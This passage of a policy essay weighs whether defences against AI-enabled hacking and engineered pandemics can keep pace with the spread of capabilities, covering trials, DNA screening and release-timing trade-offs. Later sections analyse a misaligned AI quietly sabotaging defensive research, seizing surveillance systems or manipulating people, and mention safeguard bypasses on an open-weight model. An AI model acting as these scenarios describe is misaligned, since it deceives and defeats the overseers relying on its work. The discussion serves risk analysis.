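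The discovery went about as well for defenders as such a discovery can, because the companies that found the weaknesses told the government first and a replacement already existed. But secrecy gives defenders only limited time. If a rival repeated the work in four months, the average lag of open-weight models, it would succeed by April 2027, before OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish switching. A rival could take longer, since the companies used unreleased models, but rivals now know there are weaknesses to find.

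Switching encryption also can't protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Suppose someone intercepts a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2036. If the old encryption fails in 2030, the interceptor can read the message six years early, even if the sender switched in 2027.

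Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to switch encryption methods quickly, rather than on trusting any single one. This agility would also help if AI later found a weakness in the new standards.

### Which side is ahead, and for how long

Current evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over organisations that patch slowly or run old equipment. Neither side has a clear advantage when the targets are large technology companies, banks or well-equipped governments. These defenders can use the same models as attackers, often get them first and can hire people to install the fixes, but their systems were also the ones that failed in November.

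The attackers' advantage over slow organisations will probably last at least through 2027. Open-weight models are likely to become better at writing exploits in that time, while many organisations will still be applying this year's fixes. Where security depends on replacing equipment, the advantage could last many years.

The long-run case for defence is plausible but unproven. In the worked example, defenders find 99 per cent of flaws, but attackers still have at least five usable ones unless organisations install at least 96 per cent of the fixes. Nobody has shown that AI can find so large a share of the flaws in a big system, and many organisations install far fewer fixes than that. Automatic updates and better isolation may therefore improve security more than another advance in bug-finding would.

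A distributed exit can tolerate some break-ins, but it requires that no attacker be able to disable most defenders at once. Shared components are therefore the greatest danger. A flaw in one hospital's records system harms that hospital and its patients, but a flaw in a common operating system or encryption method could expose thousands of organisations on the same day. States that run different software and can change their encryption quickly would be hard to disable together, even if each suffered frequent intrusions.

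## Defence against engineered pandemics

Biology is the hardest case for a distributed exit. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, but protecting a million rooms against airborne disease takes at least a million lamps or filters. The harm is also harder to contain, because an engineered disease released in one place could infect people everywhere, including those who live under careful governments and use well-aligned AI. One successful attacker is enough, so buildings and people have to be protected before anyone knows the protection is needed.

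Suppose 10,000 people were able to start a pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The annual risk would be about 1 per cent, although almost none of them would ever do it.

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) explains why defenders can't wait for an outbreak. A disease may spread before people feel ill, existing vaccines may not work against it, and nobody knows in advance which pathogen to prepare for. Cleaning indoor air works against many airborne diseases at once, even before anyone notices an outbreak, and it doesn't reveal which threats worry the defenders most. But equipment that runs every day has to meet higher standards than emergency equipment. It must be cheap to run, safe over years of exposure and acceptable to the people around it, and it must keep working when they neglect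 it.

### Three layers of defence

Buterin proposes combining several partial defences. He supposes that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that lead infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. He gives no data for these illustrative numbers and expects future technology to do much better.

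A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune or protected. An outbreak shrinks when the actual number falls below 1. An eighteenfold reduction would lower that number to 0.17 for a disease with an R₀ of 3, and to 0.83 for one with an R₀ of 15, roughly that of measles.

That calculation assumes that everyone has all three defences. If people mix evenly and only a share *f* of contacts is protected, the reproduction number becomes

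R = R₀(1 − *f* + *f*/18),

which is below 1 only if *f* is greater than (18/17)(1 − 1/R₀). The middle column below gives the coverage this requires. The last column shows what would be enough if each defence reached its own random share of contacts, instead of all three protecting the same ones.

| R₀ | Coverage needed if the same contacts get all three | Coverage needed for each defence if spread independently |
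|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 35% |
| 3 | 71% | 52% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% |

Spreading the defences out works better because each one prevents the most transmission where no other is in place. Stronger immunity prevents a third of transmission between people who have no other protection, but where clean air and testing have already cut transmission to a twelfth, preventing a third of what remains removes only a thirty-sixth of the original amount.

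Rich places would probably get all three defences and poor places none. National averages would then be misleading. If 71 per cent of a country were protected and the rest lived in districts whose residents mostly mixed with each other, a disease with an R₀ of 3 would still spread through those districts almost unhindered.

Coverage below the threshold still slows an outbreak. With half of contacts protected, an R₀ of 3 falls to about 1.6. Starting from one case, the tenth round of transmission would infect about 100 people instead of 59,000. That could give a government time to distribute masks or begin making a vaccine, but it would not end the outbreak.

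### Cleaner air

Air cleaning has the best evidence of the three, and most of it is disappointing. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 91 English care homes to use portable air filters or carry on as usual. Residents with filters had 0.92 times as many respiratory infections as the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. The trial therefore detected no benefit, though it can't rule out a reduction in infections of a quarter.

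Germicidal ultraviolet light, which inactivates microbes in the air, did about as well in four Australian care homes. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.91 times as many infections while the lamps were on, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09. A separate analysis of the trend over the whole trial found a statistically significant drop of 12.2 per cent in infections a week, but it deserves less weight because the researchers added it after extending the trial.

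A fourfold reduction would mean a ratio of 0.25, which is far outside both intervals. If cleaner air cut transmission by a factor of only 1.1, the three defences together would cut it by a factor of about 5 instead of 18. Stopping a disease with an R₀ of 3 would then require 84 per cent coverage, and even complete coverage could not stop one with an R₀ much above 5.

That may be too pessimistic, because the English trial used fairly weak filters. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old, so a room with two air changes an hour would need six more for a fourfold reduction. Each bedroom filter delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour. In a 15-square-metre room with a 2.5-metre ceiling, that adds only 1.6 air changes an hour and cuts the concentration by a factor of 1.8. Hay and colleagues doubt that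 residents would have accepted more or stronger filters, because of the noise, cold draughts and cost.

Stronger equipment would not help against infections that spread by touch or at close range. Perfectly clean room air can cut transmission fourfold only if at least three-quarters of infections spread through the air over longer distances. Hay and colleagues know of no data on how much each route contributes, and suggest long-range spread may be minor in care homes.

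Conditions can be more favourable outside care homes. Lerner and colleagues cite a tuberculosis outbreak at a university where ventilation of 14 to 15 air changes an hour reduced infections among close contacts by 97 per cent. But tuberculosis spreads almost entirely through the air, so this is close to the best case for ventilation. Good trials in these settings are scarce. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* found 62 relevant publications, of which only five were intervention studies.

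The most promising technology is far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can shine directly on people within exposure limits. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite a study in which similar lamps had the same effect as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. In their own trial in Denmark, a care home with lamps in its common rooms had 88 per cent fewer hospital-treated infections than homes without lamps. But a home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms had only 31 per cent fewer than homes without lamps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

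Having more lamps should not reduce the benefit, so something other than the light probably explains part of the result. The researchers did not assign homes at random, tested each arrangement in only one home, and call their findings preliminary. One of them worked for the company that made the lamps.

A French trial should provide a better test. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, 12 nursing homes alternate between working ultraviolet devices and identical-looking ones with the light blocked, so neither staff nor residents know which they have. The second period was due to end in April 2026. Because the trial uses conventional germicidal devices, even a clear result would leave the effect of far-UVC uncertain. For now, Lerner and colleagues recommend air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps that treat only the upper part of a room, because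 the long-term safety and effectiveness of far-UVC are still open questions.

Cost is not the main obstacle to installing air filters, at least in care homes. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a home about £10,000 over five years, or £154 million in total for all care homes in England. Governments would find this spending easier to justify if trials showed that the filters worked. Building owners also have too little reason to pay, since much of the benefit goes to people their occupants would otherwise infect elsewhere.

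### Instant testing and early warning

Buterin imagines sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected. Testing and isolation would have to prevent two-thirds of onward infections to cut transmission threefold. If 80 per cent of infected people isolated when told, they would have to do so early enough to prevent five-sixths of the infections they would otherwise cause. Buterin cites no trial of such a system, and the threefold figure assumes that most people are able and willing to stay at home.

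Early warning for whole communities already exists. Ordinary laboratory tests check for particular known pathogens, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect new ones. The Center for Health Security's *Genomic surveillance* (2026) notes that metagenomic sequencing has been slower and more expensive than targeted testing, though costs have fallen.

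The largest public dataset of this kind comes from CASPER, an American network that sequences wastewater. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. The results tracked the rise and fall of Covid, influenza and another common respiratory virus. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity nonprofit and one of the network's partners, reports that CASPER found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, but nobody yet knows how many measles cases it missed.

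Sensitivity to a new disease is harder to establish. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes an estimate based on known viruses, which calculates the fraction of sequences that come from each virus when 1 per cent of people are infected. If that fraction were one in ten million, a sample of a billion sequences would contain about 100 from the virus, but only about one if 0.01 per cent of people were infected. People might shed more of a new virus into wastewater than they do of known ones, or much less. Because some respiratory diseases are hard to detect in wastewater, SecureBio also tests nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and had collected over 16,000 by March.

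Speed matters as much as sensitivity. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says it takes fourteen days to get from collecting a sample to an actionable result. CASPER's best time as of March was seven days. With a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio hopes to reduce the time to three days. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would be about 13 times as large after fourteen days as after three. AI has already cut the number of suspicious sequences that people must review by about 80 per cent.

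The grant is meant to show that fast detection is possible. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take far more money. A warning doesn't prevent infections by itself, so its value depends on having masks, tests and treatments ready.

### Stronger immunity

Buterin suggests that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs might cut transmission by a factor of 1.5. This is the smallest factor in his calculation and the least supported, and he cites no trial for it. He also imagines an automatic process that turns the genetic sequence of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems, which anyone could apply locally. This would suit a distributed exit well, because communities would not have to wait for a distant factory. But people would have to trust a new treatment enough to take it while healthy, and nobody could run a normal safety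 trial within days. Without this layer, the other two would still cut transmission by a factor of 12 if Buterin's figures for them were right.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

It may be easier to stop an attack before it starts. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen both the order and the customer. Screening requires the cooperation of a limited number of companies rather than the owners of millions of buildings.

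Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and it went to the commerce committee. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Suppliers would face random tests with disguised orders and could lose their certification if they did not comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which lists the bill as introduced. The rules would also cover companies that sell DNA-making machines.

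AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* stresses that a bill requiring screening would apply to every supplier with American customers. A second bill would have the national standards institute write the technical standards. Universal coverage matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. American law can't require screening by foreign companies that sell only to foreign customers, so other countries would need similar rules.

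Screening relies on regulators and a bottleneck, so it fits poorly with Buterin's preference for decentralised defence. But it leaves people free to develop and run AI, and several countries can enforce it separately. This makes it compatible with a distributed exit, unlike giving one government control of all powerful models.

### How much AI helps an attacker

In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Computer-based tests suggest that AI helps novices substantially with biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the increase in accuracy. SecureBio reports that the best models now outscore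 every expert it has tested in the expert's own field.

The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

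The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attackers must still obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. They want governments to make these steps harder by screening DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

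The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so current models could have a larger effect than its upper estimate of 2.62. It also tested only novices. AI might give more help to people with laboratory training, because they already have more of the practical skills.

Even a modest increase from AI matters when the starting risk is high. If AI multiplied the 1 per cent annual risk in the opening example by 1.4, the chance of going a century without an engineered pandemic would fall from 37 to 24 per cent.

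Offence therefore has the advantage in biology once an attacker has overcome the practical barriers. Those barriers provide most of today's protection. The demonstrated reductions from cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immunity fall far short of eighteenfold. Screening is the most practical way to strengthen the barriers soon, but it can't replace cleaner air and stronger immunity, because a system that stops 99 out of 100 attackers still leaves everyone exposed to the one it misses.

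## Whether defences are deployed before dangerous capabilities spread

A defence that works in principle fails if people install it too late. Filters in half a city's buildings give little protection to the other half, and a patch doesn't help someone whose computer was attacked the week before. Defenders therefore have a deadline, which depends on how soon a dangerous capability reaches people who would misuse it.

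### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". She starts from the observation that the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, while matching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A government can find out who is building the strongest AI by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from getting help with smallpox it has to control a fixed level of ability, which smaller and smaller computers can provide. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns land.

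The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when anyone can get it. Let W be the warning before the capability first appears at the frontier, L the public lag and D the time it takes to build and install a defence. The defence is ready in time only if

W + L ≥ D.

With six months' warning (W) and a six-month lag before the capability becomes public (L), defenders have twelve months, enough to finish a ten-month programme but not a two-year one. W is negative if a company builds a dangerous model and tells nobody for two months. L can fall to zero if a new technique makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

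Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can forecast dangerous capabilities better, for instance by testing how much their models help novices, and they can delay open release. Even so, she does not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

She limits the argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful about AI takeover because societies have often adapted to technologies that gave bad people more power, but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The inequality suggests a further reason, since a frontier system that attacks has the capability from the first day, so L is zero and defenders have only whatever warning came before.

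### The buffers for hacking and biology

Hacking has provided the first real test. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which warned defenders of what was coming. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparable models had arrived. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a similar interval using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

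Defenders found flaws quickly in that time, but repairs took longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update counts more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found by late May. In a separate tally of open-source software, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 (12 per cent) of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available.

The damage so far looks serious but not catastrophic. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Little had visibly changed in the weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, but then "Black October" brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported break-ins. Lambert still expects people to muddle through, but he is nervous and no longer sure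 that "fine" is the right word.

Defenders have had a longer warning in biology. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer before dangerous capabilities spread had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of doing so. She suggested screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad antivirals and monitoring for new diseases. But the Senate bill on DNA screening dates only from January 2026, and the largest public dataset from wastewater sequencing covers about 4 per cent of Americans.

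Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' head start might have given the makers of important software enough time to find and patch their own flaws with Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that a government with much more computing power than an attacker could still lose, because designing and releasing a pathogen may be easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population.

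### How societies adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society must use its buffer. The society identifies and assesses a risk, compares possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked, then repeats the cycle with whatever risk remains. The paper calls a society resilient if it can do this well. Societies can still waste a long warning, as they did when they took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

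The paper divides the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restrictions on AI affect development and diffusion. Adaptation leaves those as they are and reduces the harm that follows. One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to particular people, in order to steal weapon designs from an arms manufacturer:

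- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can make punishment more credible.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. Staff can learn to recognise suspicious emails, and the manufacturer can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. If the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign state that buys the stolen files can't tell which designs to trust.

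The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose criminals send 1,000 such emails a year, 2 per cent of them succeed and each success costs £500,000. The total loss is £10 million. If avoidance halves the number of emails, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to £1.25 million. Remedy can't help after an extinction, so protection against the worst threats would have to come from avoidance and defence alone.

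Unlike Toner, Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to loss of control. In their example, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human review and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions. These measures could work against a gradual handover, but they assume that people still have the power to remove the system.

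### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation aims to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put resilience first. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would need power over open weights, paid access to closed models and perhaps the movement of researchers. They would face the same demand for control with the next dangerous technology. If a cheaper training method defeated the controls, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

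In some historical cases the American government limited or dropped controls on dangerous technology, and in others it expanded its powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a draft bill would have banned bomb-making instructions from the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption, which became the basis of online banking and commerce. But terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of surveillance by the FBI.

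Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the American federal government handles badly. Restricting a few companies is easier, since the president can do it alone. They cite a letter from members of Congress about coordination on cyber risks as one of the few signs of action, but it contains only recommendations. This is a serious weakness in their case, because a policy that depends on governments becoming more competent may not produce much within a six-month buffer.

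### The case for temporary restrictions

Underinvestment in defences is the best argument for temporarily holding back some capabilities. If hospitals and water companies are still unprepared when a capability is released, attackers can use it against them, and nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues, in their framework for open-weight releases, accept that whether a model is safe to release can depend on how resilient society is at the time. They also note that open weights help defenders build their own protection, so delay hampers defence too.

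How much a delay achieves depends on D. Suppose defenders install a defence at a steady pace and start when the buffer does. The table compares a six-month buffer with a nine-month one:

| Time needed to install it everywhere | Installed after six months | Installed after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 50% | 75% |
| 5 years | 10% | 15% |
| 20 years | 2.5% | 3.75% |

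Three extra months help most with defences that take about a year to deploy. They make little difference to installing air filters in every building, but could be enough to introduce a quick measure such as DNA screening. The table also assumes that defenders use the time. The Stimson Center warns that focusing on keeping models away from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from better infrastructure.

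Restrictions by one country may not work for long, since the US government has no power over what Z.AI, a Chinese company, publishes. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines so that criminals can't choose the more permissive country's models. Michael O'Hanlon replies that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear facilities because they lack a large, distinctive footprint. Even a short delay needs some cooperation, though less than a permanent ban.

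Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry more about improvised restrictions. In June 2026 the American government blocked Mythos and held back OpenAI's latest model, then reversed both decisions by the end of the month. The reversal is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that controls keep growing. But a company that expects an arbitrary crackdown has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability, which leaves others less time to prepare for it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want civilian experts to prepare tests and standards in advance, especially for open models.

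Supporters of resilience and supporters of temporary restrictions agree more than it appears from their slogans. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and she favours delays herself. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders more time. Short, targeted delays seem justified where defenders have a plan they can finish in the time gained.

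### Armouring sheep or hunting wolves

Buterin's preference for building protection over hunting down threats is partly a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom suggested that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless societies became far better at preventing its misuse. For example, if anyone could build a city-destroying bomb at home, ordinary policing would eventually fail.

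Buterin complains that discussions of the hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could prevent this. He argues that hunting down every threat won't work in a world of several powers, because each state's efforts to secure itself would alarm the others, and because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo wants to decide case by case. His comparison with policing murder shows that societies can defend themselves by catching attackers as well as by shielding potential victims, and that this doesn't require a world government, because each country runs its own police. But policing works partly because a murderer usually kills few people before being caught. If police caught nine out of ten bioterrorists after their first pandemic, they would have prevented very little. When threats cross borders and can't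 be reversed, police have to act before an attack, which requires watching many more people.

Some measures make attacks harder without armouring every building or watching every citizen. DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders, and software updates protect people without anyone having to identify the attackers. A distributed exit can combine such measures with ordinary policing, as long as no single authority controls all of them.

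Kokotajlo would go further and have states govern AI development together. He accepts that this is "one hegemon", but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a commenter on his post, replied that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto any resolution, so China or the United States could block a binding treaty. Limiting such a body's power so that it poses no threat may also leave it unable to stop a determined state.

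### Whether anyone builds defences beforehand

In the same discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, challenged those who expect gradual progress to keep defence ahead. He pointed to AI-induced psychosis, in which people develop delusions during conversations with chatbots. He asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments didn't invest heavily in defences before Covid, and didn't even shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous after it.

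One example can't show that defences always come too late, and this one is unusual. Someone with a delusion may not want an AI that argues against it, and the developer of the original chatbot is better placed to prevent the harm than an outsider with a second chatbot. As a counterexample, Bernardi and colleagues describe how two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. Fuzzers and Project Glasswing also gave defenders useful tools before attackers had used them to cause a disaster.

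In these cases, software companies had money, clear responsibility for their own products and customers who would blame them for failures. Nobody has the same incentive to prevent a stranger's delusions or to clean the air in somebody else's building. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest where the benefit goes to people other than whoever pays. Gradual progress gives defenders time, but somebody still has to fund and organise the work.

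### Defence against manipulation

The three preconditions of Buterin's argument concern physical security, hacking and persuasion. Buterin thinks governments could either all depend on one supplier for physical security or combine local and open-source technology. Lukas Finnveden suggested in reply that even a national military could use AI from several companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this, but predicted it would not, because the delay would hurt it in a race with China and its leaders would already trust their AI.

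Persuasion is a particular danger because it could stop all the other defences from being built. Buterin proposes a less uniform media environment and personal AI that runs on its user's device and is loyal to that user. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a phone, and expects people to pay for protection against scams. With such an AI, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have help from a system only slightly less capable. Buterin argues that if the important decisions fall within a few years, it may be enough to equip only politicians, civil servants and key programmers by then.

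Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could supply the analyser. In *AI 2027*, no company has an AI that is both nearly as capable as the leader's and trustworthy, and American officials would not trust a Chinese one. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicted that nobody in it could build the analysers until 2028, by which time the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

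This is less likely today than in the scenario, because rivals are only a short way behind the leader and several companies could offer an analyser close to the frontier. But the best model that fits on a single chip is far behind the leader, so for now people have to choose between a strong analyser that somebody else controls and a weaker one on their own device. A weaker model might still catch false claims by checking them against reliable sources, but it would be less help against an argument that uses only true statements and leaves out the important ones.

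### Sabotage of defensive research

AI systems will probably do much of the work on new defences, so a misaligned one could make sure they fail. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Viliam, another commenter, imagined an AI that designs a virus and then sells filters that work against every virus except that one.

Davidson hoped that a comparison with human experts' ideas would expose such neglect, but Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant. He compared the employees to the many people who don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. Outside experts could easily list reforms the company hasn't made, he said, but little happens.

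Finnveden objected that employees have much more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. The employees are more like a government and an overwhelming majority of the public acting together, whose pressure on OpenAI would probably work. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company wanted defences and distrusted its AI. He had assumed that the leaders trusted it and only some junior staff were suspicious.

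The disagreement is largely about whether leaders will distrust their AI before they have proof that it is misaligned. Current evidence could encourage them to trust it too much. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, but a more capable system might hide its sabotage better. People can reduce the danger by building and testing as many defences as possible before AI can deceive them about whether those defences work.

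## Where the conditions conflict

Defenders need dangerous capabilities to spread slowly so that they have time to prepare, but a balance of power requires capabilities to spread quickly so that no leader gets out of its rivals' reach. A strategy that depends on both defense and a balance of power can't simply maximize diffusion.

### A window for the lag

In the timing model, several AI powers can coexist only if the laggard's lag is shorter than the attack time minus the defence time (AT − DT). For society to adapt, the lag before a capability becomes public must be at least as long as the time it takes to install a defence minus the warning (D − W). If a single lag L has to do both jobs, it must satisfy

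D − W ≤ L < AT − DT.

This window is an inference from combining Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model with Toner's adaptation buffers, and neither source derives it. Its two halves concern different dangers, since DT is the time a rival power needs to protect itself from the leader, and D is the time hospitals, utilities and everyone else need to protect themselves from misuse. If the leader's closest rival publishes its weights as soon as it has trained a model, the rival and the public catch up on the same day, so a single lag applies to both.

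The durations in this table are invented:

| Defence that society needs | Lag must be under (AT − DT) | Lag must be at least (D − W) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches | 12 − 4 = 8 months | 10 − 5 = 5 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Air filters in public buildings | 12 − 4 = 8 months | 24 − 5 = 19 months | Empty |
| Software patches, if AI halves attack and defence times | 6 − 2 = 4 months | 10 − 5 = 5 months | Empty |

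With a lag of six months, the rival can defend itself and society can install its patches in time. Air filters need a lag of 19 months, but at that lag the leader could attack eleven months before its rival had a defence. The same lag between two developers can therefore be safe for one threat and unsafe for another. Faster progress is dangerous even if it speeds up attack and defence equally, as the last row shows, because the upper limit on the lag shrinks while people still install patches at the old pace.

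Two changes can reopen the window. If a rival builds its defences before the leader's takeoff, the upper limit no longer applies to attacks those defences can stop. More warning reduces the lower limit. Air filters would have a window if defenders had more than 16 months' warning instead of five, and slower progress at the frontier could provide that warning without anybody falling further behind.

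### Staged release

Rival lag and public lag don't have to be equal. Suppose a few developers stay within two months of one another, but all wait 19 months before publishing their weights. In the air-filter example, rivals could then defend themselves and buildings would have their filters in time. Developers can arrange this through staged release, giving a new model first to selected defenders, then to paying customers under safeguards, and only later to everyone. Project Glasswing was a short version of staged release.

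The least patient developer determines the public lag. If four developers hold their weights back for 19 months but a fifth, four months behind them, publishes immediately, the public lag is four months. Chinese open-weight companies are in roughly the fifth developer's position today, so American companies can't create a long public lag by themselves.

Some existing policies may work against staged release. Toner points out that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone who stacks eight of them in a basement, but could reduce how many developers can build world-class computing clusters. Such controls therefore reduce the number of rivals the leader has more reliably than they delay the public's access to a given capability, whereas staged release needs the opposite.

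The drawback of staged release is that whoever chooses the early recipients gains power. A hospital or country that isn't on the list is exposed for longer, while companies on the list gain an advantage over their competitors. Anthropic chose the recipients in April 2026, and after the June directive the American government approved a set of American organisations first. Both Anthropic and the government could have used their lists to reward friends.

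Developers have less power over who gets early access if they choose separately, since an applicant refused by one can try another. But a long delay before public release requires all of them to hold back together, and an agreement to do that could easily become an agreement about whom to serve. Fixing the date of general release in advance would limit this power, but it would also commit developers to releasing the model even if the defences weren't ready.

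### Close rivals leave little time for alignment

A developer facing competition will accept an alignment tax only if the resulting delay is shorter than the part of its lead it is willing to lose. If coexistence requires the lead to be under eight months, no leader can spend more than eight months on alignment without falling behind. In practice, leads are much shorter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

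The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the work needs far more time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. If he is right, any lead long enough for alignment would be too long for coexistence, so developers can get the time only by slowing down together.

Fast diffusion also brings in developers who do less alignment work. Suppose three careful developers each have a 95 per cent chance of aligning their systems, and they are then joined by ten less careful developers who each have a 70 per cent chance. If the results are independent, the expected number of misaligned systems rises from 0.15 to 3.15, and the chance that every system is aligned falls from 86 per cent to 2 per cent. But the expected number of aligned systems also rises, from about three to about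 ten, so whether the newcomers make the world safer depends on how well aligned systems can defend against misaligned ones.

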